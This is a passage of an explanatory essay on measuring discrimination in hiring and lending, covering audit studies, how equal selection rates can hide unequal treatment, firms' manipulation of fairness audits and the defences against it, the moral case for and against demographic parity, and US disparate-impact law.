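In the first two rows, the employer does not penalise B, but the gap is 5 points against B when the résumé is weak and 5 points in B's favour when it is strong. Tests that are more accurate for one group than the other can reverse a gap in the same way. In the third row, the employer does penalise B, but the experiment finds no gap because B is the more variable group and has more people far enough above average to make up for a weak résumé.

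In 2012 the economist David Neumark showed how to correct for this if the experiment includes résumés of different quality. Adding a qualification worth 0.5 to both groups' résumés in the third row raises the contact rates to 30.9% for A and 27.4% for B. On the bell curve, A moves from −1 to −0.5 and B from −1 to −0.6. The same qualification moves A by 0.5 and B by 0.4, so B's standard deviation must be 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times A's. Without the added qualification, A was therefore 1 short of the cut-off and B was 1.25 short, which makes the hidden penalty 0.25.

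Neumark's correction assumes that a qualification is worth the same in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés raised callbacks more for white names than for Black names. Under this assumption, employers saw Black applicants as more variable. Since callbacks were rare, the extra variation would have helped Black applicants, and the raw gap would understate the penalty. But employers may instead have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, and the method would wrongly count this as greater variation. When Neumark applied his correction to their data, he still found discrimination against Black applicants.

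The objection matters more for estimating the size of the penalty, or for applying the result to stronger or weaker applicants than those in the experiment, than for finding out whether employers use group membership. In the first row of the table, changing the name changes some decisions, whatever the employer's reason, and Kline and colleagues say they are measuring unequal treatment "however motivated".

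An experiment on language models by Wang and colleagues provides another reason to vary the résumés. Post-trained models gave women and Black candidates more credit than men and white candidates for the same skills. But when a résumé showed no work experience, the models imposed an extra penalty on women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, which a test using only experienced applicants would have missed.

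### What swap tests miss

An experiment measures the gap among invented applicants, not among real ones. An employer with a 2-point gap in an experiment could have a much larger gap among its real applicants, or one in the opposite direction, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Kline and colleagues also applied only for entry-level jobs, at firms whose hiring websites suited their method, and observed only the employer's first contact.

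A swap test also detects only direct use of group membership. Suppose software rejects everyone with a career break and selects 60% of the other qualified applicants. If 30% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men have had a break, the software selects 42% of qualified women and 57% of qualified men. But changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the decision, so the swap test shows a gap of zero. It would also have shown no gap from the diploma requirement in the Griggs case if the power company had applied the requirement to everyone.

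Swapping names can't test screening tools that don't show names, such as the online games in which Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in scores. The large experiment on employers by Kline and colleagues would also have missed such an effect, because they gave every fictitious applicant answers that would pass when a firm required a personality test or similar assessment.

Arnold and colleagues point out this limit and a practical one, that researchers cannot send fictitious defendants before a bail judge. Their study used real defendants.

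Software can also be tested on a whole population of invented applicants. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) used US population surveys to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and home states occur together roughly as they do in reality. Seven language models, some of which read the résumés as images, scored each applicant from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the average difference between groups into the part that operates through education and experience, the part that operates through names and addresses, and a remainder called the direct effect.

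They carried out 120 such analyses, each for either sex or race, across different models, occupations and résumé formats. In 53 of them, education and experience contributed to the difference, as did names and addresses. In 6, the direct effect and the other two parts roughly cancelled out, leaving almost no overall difference in scores.

Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 analyses in which the résumés neither stated the applicant's group nor included a photograph. Since the models were given only the résumé, this effect probably reflects details that the researchers' categories left out, such as the exact first name. The division also depends on treating education and experience as legitimate qualifications. If a model favored applicants for education that the job did not require, as with the diplomas in Griggs, the researchers would be counting an unjustified disadvantage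 as a difference in qualifications.

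## How equal selection rates can conceal unequal treatment

An employer that chose interviewees by lottery, giving every applicant a 26% chance, would have a selection-rate gap only by luck. Raghavan and Kim point out that random choices pass any test of equal selection rates, although they don't predict who can do the job. The lottery does treat the groups equally, since qualified men and qualified women have the same 26% chance. Other employers can reach equal rates while treating people unequally. They may select qualified members of one group less often than qualified members of the other, and the overall rates can still match if the first group has a larger share of qualified members or if its unqualified members are selected more often.

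### Careful selection in one group and careless selection in another

*A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that hires 35% of its male applicants after rigorous screening and 35% of its female applicants almost indiscriminately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each are qualified. The careful screening picks 33 qualified men and 2 unqualified ones. The careless screening works no better than a lottery, so about half of the 35 women it picks, say 17, are qualified.

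| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 35 of 100 (35%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Qualified applicants hired | 33 of 50 (66%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 2 of 50 (4%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Hired applicants who are qualified | 33 of 35 (94%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| Rejected applicants who are qualified | 17 of 65 (26%) | 33 of 65 (51%) |

A qualified man is almost twice as likely to be hired as a qualified woman, but the selection-rate gap is zero. Later, 33 of the 35 men hired do well, but only 17 of the 35 women do. A manager who already believed that women were worse at the job would take this as confirmation, although the men and women who applied were equally qualified. Software trained on the company's records could make the same mistake. The outcome test would also be misleading, because the women's lower success rate suggests that the company set a lower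 standard for them.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which an employer selects from two groups at equal rates but chooses poorly from one of them. The employer could do this deliberately, by hiring unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later, or accidentally, by choosing the group's members at random. Dwork and colleagues add that some firms apparently invite enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors who count interviews, but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Their source is a private communication, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

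Software can also select less accurately from one group than another without anyone intending it. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models can be much less accurate for some groups than for others when they are trained on different amounts of data from each group.

A single rule for everyone can also pick the wrong people from one group. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures, one that steers its most talented students towards finance and one that steers them towards science and engineering. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 40 are talented and 30 are economics graduates. In the first group, 25 of the economics graduates are talented, but in the second only 5 are. An employer that hires all the economics graduates selects 30% of each group. It hires 25 of the 40 talented people in the first group (62.5%) and 5 of the 40 in the second (12.5%). Swapping the names on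 the résumés would not reveal this, because the employer looks only at the degree.

### Cut-offs and subgroups

These problems become harder to notice when developers aim for equal rates. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often test a finished model's selection rates. If the rates differ significantly, they remove the data that contribute to the difference, rebuild the model, and test it again until it passes. This may be a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, but it also makes the firm harder to sue. The developers can finish without learning whether the data they removed helped identify qualified people.

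A firm can also choose a cut-off at which the rates happen to match. In the earlier example, men's and women's scores had the same average but men's varied more, so a cut-off at the average passes half of each group. If a recruiter then works down the ranking and stops at a score of 60, the recruiter will interview about seven times as many men as women from equal numbers of applicants. An audit of the software's pass rates would not detect this gap in interviews, even though the software's ranking led to it.

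Pooling different jobs can hide gaps in some of them, and combining subgroups can likewise hide gaps that run in opposite directions. The employer in the earlier example had equal selection rates by sex and by race, but White women and Black men were half as likely to be selected as White men and Black women.

Dwork and colleagues describe how equal rates can conceal unequal treatment in advertising. A landlord could advertise a flat to 10% of each of two racial groups, but choose people who are looking for a flat from one group and people who are not looking from the other. Both groups would see the advertisement at the same rate, and nearly all the replies would come from the first group.

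Auditors can check smaller groups, but the number of combinations of characteristics grows quickly. Two sexes, six racial groups, four age bands and disability status produce 96 combinations, many of which will have too few applicants to test. Morse and colleagues think comparing every combination would take too many resources and recommend looking first at how the recorded characteristics relate to one another.

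Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider checks that compare an average between two groups, such as the average number of favourable decisions. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes any finite number of these checks will always fail another, although the failed check may concern a difference that nobody would call unfair. They also prove that, under some assumptions about the data, adding well-chosen checks steadily reduces the largest difference that the checks can miss.

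### Comparing whole score distributions

One response to the problem of convenient cut-offs is to compare the groups' whole distributions of scores. *Retiring ΔDP* does this by averaging the selection-rate gap across all cut-offs. It applies the measure to an ordinary model and two models trained with existing methods for reducing unfairness. The table shows the results for men and women in a standard dataset of 45,222 people, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

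| Model | Accuracy | Difference in average score | Gap at the chosen cut-off | Average gap across all cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 85.5% | 25.9 points | 21.8 points | 25.9 points |
| Model penalised for a difference in average scores | 85.0% | 1.3 points | 15.6 points | 12.9 points |
| Model trained to stop a second model from guessing sex from its scores | 76.3% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

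The second model came close to its target of equal average scores, but about half of the average gap across cut-offs remained. A developer who reported only the difference in average scores would have claimed a 95% improvement.

The third model's selection rates were nearly equal at every cut-off, but it lost much of its accuracy. About 75% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate as this model. That would also make selection rates equal, because nobody would be selected. The third model's scores still ranked people better than chance, but an auditor who looked only at the gaps would prefer this model without seeing the loss of accuracy.

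Matching the groups' whole score distributions prevents a firm from passing by choosing a convenient cut-off. It also puts the same share of each group at the top of the ranking, which helps if a recruiter later works down the list. But the comparison uses only scores and group labels, so it provides no more information about qualifications than the selection-rate gap does. Suppose an employer scores 100 men carefully, then assigns the same 100 scores to 100 women at random. The two distributions are identical and the gap is zero at every cut-off, but the women's scores are unrelated to their qualifications.

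Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' qualification rates differ, no score can have the same distribution in both groups and also be calibrated, meaning accurate as a probability, in each. For example, if 60% of one group and 28% of the other are qualified, calibrated scores must average 0.60 in the first group and 0.28 in the second, but identical distributions have the same average.

### Choosing the test data and changing the answers

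A firm that tests its software before release also has to choose whom to test it on. Suppose its test data include 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. The software selects 70% of qualified men, 50% of qualified women and 10% of unqualified people of either sex. That means it selects 40 men and 30 women, for an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the firm adds 20 qualified women to the data, the software selects 40 of the 120 women, or 33.3%. The ratio rises to 0.83 and the software passes, even though qualified women are still 20 percentage points less likely to be selected than qualified men.

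Raghavan and Kim warn that audits before release give firms a reason to add strong female candidates to their test data. Checking the proportion of women in the data would not expose this, because the women's qualifications must be representative too. A regulator could not easily supply one dataset for every firm, because some software analyses video interviews and other software reads questionnaires. Even an honest firm may struggle to get representative data, because a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta.

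If a fairness test checks for a statistically significant gap in selection rates, a firm can improve its chances of passing by using less data. If the underlying selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, cutting the sample from 100 people of each sex to 50 raises the chance of missing the difference from about 63% to 79%. An auditor can guard against this by asking for a confidence interval, which would be very wide with so few people.

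*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a firm trying to mislead its auditor can sometimes pass the four-fifths rule by choosing an audit sample that still looks representative. A supervisor therefore needs access to the full data.

A firm could also give an auditor different answers from those it gives its users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes demographic parity as the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the answers, not on whether they are correct. It recommends that auditors collect their own examples with known correct answers. A firm that changes its answers to equalise the selection rates will get more of these examples wrong, and too many errors suggest manipulation. The examples have to remain secret, because a firm that knows what the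 auditor expects can choose answers that look both accurate and fair.

This defence requires ground truth for at least some cases, and a small manipulation may cause too few errors to stand out. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers verification queries whose answers the auditor already knows. The auditor can obtain these answers, for example, by sending the same queries to the system through its public service. The auditor can then check whether the firm's answers are consistent, even without knowing which ones are correct.

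The number of verification queries matters because a few changed answers can hide a large gap. Suppose an audit covers 500 men and 500 women, and the software selects 150 men and 100 women. By changing 20 of the women's rejections to acceptances, the firm would raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.80 and pass the four-fifths rule. If the auditor notices any changed answer to a verification query, the chance of detecting the manipulation is

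1 − (1 − m/n)^k

where m is the number of changed answers, n is the number of queries in the audit and k is the number of verification queries. With m = 20 and n = 1,000, 50 verification queries give a 64% chance of detection, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%. The firm must also be unable to tell which queries the auditor will verify.

### Testing against outcomes before release

Developers usually have information that an auditor of the finished system lacks. To build a model that predicts how long employees will stay, for example, they need records of how long past employees stayed. Raghavan and Kim therefore propose that audits before release compare selection rates and also report three measures that use these outcomes:

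1. How accurate the model is overall, at the cut-off the employer intends to use. This includes the share of qualified people it selects and the share of selected people who are qualified. If the employer will use a ranking, the audit should measure the accuracy of the ranking.
2. How accurate the model is for each group.
3. Whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group, which is calibration by group.

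If software had made the choices in the example of careful and careless selection, the second measure would expose the problem, because the software would have selected 66% of qualified men but only 34% of qualified women.

The results apply to real applicants only if those applicants resemble the people in the training data. Past employees may differ from current applicants because the employer chose them from an earlier set of applicants. Biased outcome records are a more serious problem. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women do a job well, but managers overlook the good work of a quarter of the successful women. The records then show 500 successful men and 375 successful women. Software that predicted these records perfectly would pass all three checks, although it would reject 125 qualified women and no qualified men.

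The selection rates would be 50% and 37.5%, an impact ratio of 0.75. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so comparing selection rates would reveal a possible problem that the other checks had missed. This is one reason Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison. It does not use the recorded outcomes, so biased records cannot distort it.

Closing that gap would equalise the selection rates but not the treatment. To select 500 women, the software would have to choose 125 more from the 625 recorded as unsuccessful. If it could not recognise the 125 good workers among them, about 25 of its choices would be qualified. It would then select 400 of the 500 qualified women, or 80%, but all of the qualified men. Yet the software would appear to favour women when judged by the biased records.

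Raghavan and Kim suggest looking for biased records by fitting a separate model to each group. If the best model for men is very different from the best model for women, similar people may be receiving different recorded outcomes. But accurate records could also produce this difference, as in the example of the two cultures, where an economics degree indicates talent in only one group.

After release, an employer can look for evidence about the people it turned down. Morse and colleagues suggest following the later careers of rejected applicants who had reached the shortlist, perhaps through their LinkedIn profiles, or hiring a small random sample of people who scored just below the cut-off. In the example of careful and careless selection, 51% of the rejected women and 26% of the rejected men were qualified, a difference that a large enough follow-up could detect. Hiring a sample is more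 reliable, because an applicant's later career also depends on how other employers treat women.

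## When unequal rates may be unfair even if qualifications differ

Some people consider a selection-rate gap unfair in itself, even if it matches a difference in qualifications. They may argue that the records of who is qualified are biased, that decision-makers should presume that groups are equally able, or that the differences in qualifications result from injustice.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses an example by Reuben Binns in which a lender's records show that women have repaid loans less reliably than men. Much depends on why. The records may be misleading because lenders let men pay late without marking it against them, so that equally reliable women have worse records. Or the records may be accurate, with women missing more payments because more of them are single parents, in which case the dispute is about whether the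 lender should act on them.

### Biased records and missing people

Biased records cannot distort a selection rate, so it may seem safer than measures that use recorded outcomes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes a related argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such predictions against rearrests. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a model could predict crime better and still look less accurate. Critics say that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

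This weakens an objection to fairness constraints, but it does not show that selection rates should be equal. If biased records turn a true 10-point difference in qualification rates into a recorded 20-point difference, equal selection rates are as far from the true difference as the records are. The argument for equal rates also depends on the groups being equally qualified.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, show that even this premise may not be enough. They imagine a fair world in which the same share of each group is qualified, then distort the data in one of two ways. Under label bias, some people have the wrong outcome recorded. Under selection bias, some people are missing from the data, and their chance of being missing depends on their group and whether they are qualified.

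Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and half of each group has a degree. Among people with a degree, 80% are qualified, and among the others 20% are, so each group has 500 qualified people. An employer that interviews everyone with a degree selects 50% of each group. Now suppose half of B's qualified people never enter the data, perhaps because they expect rejection and don't apply.

| Members of B | Everyone | People in the data |
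|---|---|---|
| Degree, qualified | 400 | 200 |
| Degree, not qualified | 100 | 100 |
| No degree, qualified | 100 | 50 |
| No degree, not qualified | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 |
| Share with a degree | 50% | 40% |

The same rule now selects 40% of B and 50% of A, a gap of 10 points. Qualified people are more likely to have degrees, so most of the missing people had them, and a smaller share of the remaining members of B have degrees.

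Correcting the model's estimates does not remove the gap. A model trained on these data would estimate that 67% of B's graduates and 11% of its other members are qualified. If a developer corrects those estimates to the true 80% and 20%, the average estimate in the data is 44% for B and 50% for A.

Favier and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one group loses a larger share of its qualified members than of its unqualified members and the other group does not. The only exception is when the recorded characteristics are unrelated to who in the affected group is qualified. They assume that, among equally qualified members of a group, the chance of being missing does not depend on other characteristics, such as having a degree.

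To equalize selection rates in these data, a developer would have to select 375 of B's 750 members, made up of all 300 graduates and 75 of the 450 others. Applied to the whole of B, that policy would overcorrect, selecting 58% of B compared with 50% of A.

With label bias, by contrast, everyone in B might be in the data but half of the group's qualified people might be wrongly recorded as unqualified. Half of B would still have degrees, so the correct model would show no gap, and equalising the rates would bring a biased model closer to it.

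Earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues had produced both patterns. Models trained to equalise selection rates did well under label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. One version avoided overcorrecting by measuring the rates on a representative sample of people whose outcomes were unknown. An auditor who distrusts recorded outcomes can therefore compare selection rates without them, but still needs a representative sample.

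The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit for fraud, and thousands of parents faced false accusations. Favier and colleagues note that the model's data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence.

### Presuming that groups are equally able

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the premise of equal qualifications "we're all equal". They separate the qualities a college or employer cares about, such as ability, from the measurements it has, such as test scores. If groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, a large difference in their scores must come from the test. The rival assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the scores measure ability accurately. Nobody can observe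 ability directly, so a decision-maker has to assume something about how the scores relate to it.

Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equally able, giving them nearly equal outcomes is non-discriminatory, meaning that the process from ability to decision does not push the groups apart. The groups start close together in ability and end close together in outcomes, so the process cannot have moved them far apart. The theorem concerns whole groups, so it does not guarantee that the employer picks the right people from each. If the groups really differ in ability, equal outcomes discriminate against the more able group.

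The premise also has a moral version, in which groups may differ in ability at the time of the decision, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of their local schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two versions together because the mathematics is the same, but evidence about people's abilities could refute only the factual version.

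Sometimes the records contain such evidence. In a small invented dataset from Favier and colleagues, 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a favourable outcome. Every man with a doctorate has one, and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. If errors are equally likely at every level of education, there can be no errors in the men's records, so their true rate is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two-thirds have a favourable outcome, so the records miss at most a third of the women who deserve one. The women's true rate is then at most 27% divided by two-thirds, or about 41%. Label bias alone cannot explain the gap, unless chance has distorted the percentages.

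Selection bias is harder to rule out. Favier and colleagues show that whatever difference a dataset records, the underlying rates could still be equal if certain people are missing from it. Someone who suspects selection bias therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as a survey of people who did not apply.

Where such evidence is missing, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai place it on those who believe that Black people commit more crime, because there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. That is a good reason not to assume a difference in crime rates, but it is not evidence that the rates are equal.

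### Disadvantages that people did not choose

Hertweck and colleagues consider groups that have the same potential at birth but different abilities as adults. In their example, one group has less money, so its members take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. By the time they apply for a sales job, they really are less skilled on average. The argument for equal hiring rates has three steps:

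1. It is unfair for people to bear costs because of things for which they are not responsible.
2. Applicants are not responsible for a misleading test, and they are not responsible for growing up poor.
3. An employer that should correct for the misleading test should therefore also correct for the effects of poverty on applicants' skills.

Not every difference in upbringing is unjust, although luck egalitarians object to all inequalities for which people are not responsible. John Rawls's theory allows inequalities that come from talent and motivation, if social class does not influence them and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. Some philosophers see nothing unjust in the advantage children gain when their parents read to them, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than others. Hertweck and colleagues therefore narrow the rule to say that selection rates should be equal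 if and only if the groups have equal potential and either biased measurement or an unjust disadvantage has made their measured qualifications differ.

They then argue that even this rule fails. In their example, discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, which makes a severe disorder more common among their children. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs it. If 5% of children in this group and 1% in the other would have the disorder, doctors should treat exactly those children. Treating 3% of each group would leave 20 in every 1,000 children with the disorder in the first group and cause migraines in 20 healthy children per 1,000 in the second. The groups have equal potential and the disadvantage is unjust, but equal treatment rates would only do harm.

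Hertweck and colleagues' other case involves no injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save more people per trip in a crowded city than in its suburbs. If one group mostly lives in the city and the other in the suburbs, sending the drones where they save the most lives could make people in the first group ten times as likely to survive. They think the rescuers should accept fewer rescues overall to narrow this gap, because everyone has the same claim to be saved, but they consider this case less conclusive than the first. Saving the most lives also seems unfair to everyone in the suburbs, whatever their group, so comparing rescue rates by where people live would describe the unfairness better.

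*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) helps explain why the cases differ. It argues that each standard measure of group fairness assumes something about how much a decision benefits people and who has an equal moral claim to that benefit. Demographic parity fits the flood, where everyone needs rescuing. Equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people, fits the treatment better because only some children need it.

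Sometimes the right decision also depends on what a person wants. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) considers software that helps decide on care for patients who can't speak for themselves. Making it recommend against resuscitation equally often in each racial group could override real differences in patients' wishes. But some of those wishes come from mistrust, which may have an unjust cause.

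*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) suggests that demographic parity is better described as an ideal, because equal rates would arise naturally in a fairer world. A lender can produce equal rates today without changing the conditions that made them unequal. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead proposes training models on data adjusted to represent a fairer world. Equal rates then follow from the adjusted data, but the developer has to decide what that world would look like.

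### The case for judging people by their qualifications

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 600 applicants in A and 400 in B would repay. With perfect foresight, the bank would lend only to the applicants who would repay. The table shows the mistakes it would have to make to equalise its selection rates.

| Share of each group that receives a loan | People in A who would have repaid but are refused | People in B who receive a loan and default |
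|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 0 | 200 |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity forbids perfect decisions when qualification rates differ. They propose equal opportunity instead, which a bank that made perfect decisions would satisfy because it would lend to everyone who would repay. Their measure also gives a bank a reason to collect better information about groups it assesses poorly. But a bank whose records wrongly label reliable women as defaulters can satisfy equal opportunity according to those records while refusing those women loans.

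Equal rates can also harm the people they are meant to help. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that borrowers who default face fees, penalties and more difficulty getting credit later. They derive the best cut-off from the costs and benefits of each result. If a default harms a borrower three times as much as a repaid loan helps, a loan benefits the borrower on average only when the chance of repayment is above 75%. Suppose the bank closes its gap by lending to members of B who have a 60% chance of repaying. Of every 100 such borrowers, 60 gain one unit each and 40 lose three each, so together they are 60 units worse off.

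The strength of this objection depends on what is being offered. A job interview takes only a few hours of an unsuccessful candidate's time, so interviewing more people from B is unlikely to harm them much. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that separate standards may sometimes be right, though they doubt that a fairness formula can show how far the standards should differ. A bank might use separate standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a college might use them because a diverse student body benefits everyone.

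In an expansion of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) prove that several formal fairness rules would give a college a class that was both less diverse and less academically prepared than it could have had. This result concerns rules about cause and effect, not demographic parity, but the researchers' broader advice still applies. A college that values diversity should decide how much diversity is worth compared with its other aims, then choose an admissions policy accordingly.

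Equalising rates usually requires a different cut-off for each group when qualifications differ. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the best compromises between group fairness and a decision-maker's own interests tend to take this form, even when a training algorithm produces the separate cut-offs without anyone noticing. With separate cut-offs, the bank refuses some people in A who would have received a loan if they had been in B. They could object that they did not cause B's disadvantage, but neither did B's applicants, who bear all of it under a single cut-off.

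The bank may also be the wrong institution to provide a remedy. If bad schools have left one group with fewer qualified applicants, equal hiring rates help only people who got far enough to apply, and do not improve the schools. But the schools may take decades to improve, and an employer that did not cause a disadvantage may still have a duty not to add to it.

Friedler and colleagues, drawing on the work of John Roemer, say that whether unequal rates are unfair when qualifications differ depends on when in people's lives society should make opportunities equal. One college might admit students for what they have already achieved, another for their innate potential, and a third to equalise the chances of different social classes. A college can teach admitted students some of what they missed at school, but a hospital hiring a surgeon needs someone who can already operate safely.

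### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute over the lender's records would end if everyone knew why women's records were worse. If lenders had excused men's late payments, people who favor judging applicants by their qualifications and many supporters of equal rates would want to correct the records. If single parenthood explained the difference, the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the lender should take it into account.

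Other disagreements involve both facts and values. The factual questions include how much a default harms borrowers and whether lending to more members of a group now would raise its repayment rate in ten years. Someone who opposes equal rates only because the extra loans would hurt borrowers should reconsider if the loans turn out to help them, but that finding gives no reason to reconsider if the objection is that refusing a qualified applicant because of their group is wrong.

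People who agree that a disadvantage is unjust may also prefer different remedies. The lender could offer single parents more flexible payment dates, which might help more women repay, instead of lending to more women on terms they can't meet.

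## What a gap justifies in law and in an audit report

Courts have to decide discrimination cases even when nobody knows which applicants were qualified. US law deals with this by dividing the work of proof between the two sides. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which began with the Griggs case, an employer can be liable without intending any harm. Raghavan and Kim describe three steps:

1. The people suing show, usually with statistics, that one of the employer's practices disproportionately screens out a group.
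2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the people suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

Suppose the employer in the interview example uses software that rejects anyone with a career break. Women who sued would first show that this rule lowers women's selection rate. The employer would then need evidence that people with career breaks do the job worse. If it had that evidence, the women could propose a skills test that identifies good workers just as reliably and rejects fewer women.

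At the first step, the gap justifies only a demand for an explanation. At the second, the employer must answer the question about qualifications, since it is more likely than an applicant to have the records. This can still produce the wrong result. An employer that treated everyone equally may lose because it never collected evidence, and another may win with a test that predicts performance well overall but recognises qualified men more often than qualified women.

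The people suing must also identify the practice that caused the gap. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), traces this requirement to Wards Cove v. Atonio, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. The cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the company's other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough without evidence that a specific hiring practice had produced it. The Court also required the people suing to prove that the practice was not a business necessity. Congress reversed that part in 1991, so the employer must now prove that the practice is necessary.

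### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule in the 1978 Guidelines applies at the first step, and it has never been binding even there. Raghavan and Kim point out that the federal agencies called it a "rule of thumb" for setting enforcement priorities and did not intend it to settle individual complaints.

If an employer keeps no records and has fewer members of a group in a job than the relevant labour market would suggest, the Guidelines also allow the agencies to infer that its selection process had an adverse impact (EEOC).

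The agencies normally start with the whole selection process and examine its parts only if the overall result shows adverse impact. In the earlier example, the software's ratio was 0.83 and the recruiter's was 0.80, but the overall ratio was 0.67, so the agencies would examine both steps. Courts can consider a single step even when the overall result shows no adverse impact. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written test even though Black candidates had been promoted at a higher rate than white candidates overall.

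In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988), the Supreme Court noted technical criticisms of the four-fifths rule and called it only a rule of thumb for the courts. A federal appeals court took the same view in Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a case about police officers' drug tests. Other courts have refused to rely on ratios below four-fifths when few people were involved. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plaintiff to win.

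A vendor that advertises a tool as "compliant with the four-fifths rule" is promising less than a customer may think, because courts look mainly at statistical significance, and some also ask whether the difference is large enough to matter.

### Why a less discriminatory alternative can exist

The third step is useful because reducing the gap doesn't always make selection less accurate. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, half of each group is qualified, and the employer can interview 800 people.

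| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 500 (50%) | 420 (42%) |
| Women selected | 300 (30%) | 380 (38%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Selected people who are qualified | 600 of 800 | 600 of 800 |
| Qualified men selected | 375 of 500 (75%) | 315 of 500 (63%) |
| Qualified women selected | 225 of 500 (45%) | 285 of 500 (57%) |

Both models make the right decision for 70% of applicants. The first might rely on unbroken employment and the second on a work sample. The employer loses nothing by switching to the second model, but 60 qualified men would no longer get interviews.

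The table assumes that someone knows who is qualified. In a real case, the two sides would have to estimate how each model would perform on future applicants, and Laufer and colleagues show why this is difficult. Only the firm's development data include reliable outcomes, but measuring accuracy on those data and the gap on the real applicants can make a useless model look perfect. A model could select exactly the qualified people in the development data and everyone in the applicant data. It would have 100% accuracy and no gap without having learned anything that helps predict whether the next applicant is qualified.

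Nobody would propose that model, but more ordinary ones can have a milder version of the same fault. A flexible model can memorise the people it was built on. Developers guard against this by testing models on data held out from training. By the time a case reaches court, both sides may have used all the available data to build or choose their models, leaving none for an independent test. If someone tries 1,000 models and presents the one with the smallest gap, that gap will also be small partly by luck.

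Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to project how an alternative model would perform, using a standard of reasonableness as well as the measured figures. The court can consider complexity, since a simple model is usually more likely to work on new people than a complicated one. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of usefulness can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this rarely matters in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data, and some of those were no less accurate. A company could therefore search reasonably even if it couldn't find the best possible model.

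### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, in which he told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, he also told the Justice Department and the EEOC to find and stop enforcement work that relied on the doctrine. He directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use it.

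The first large change concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. In December 2025, a Justice Department rule removed disparate impact from the department's Title VI regulations (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and the Interior have made similar changes, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. These changes matter because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

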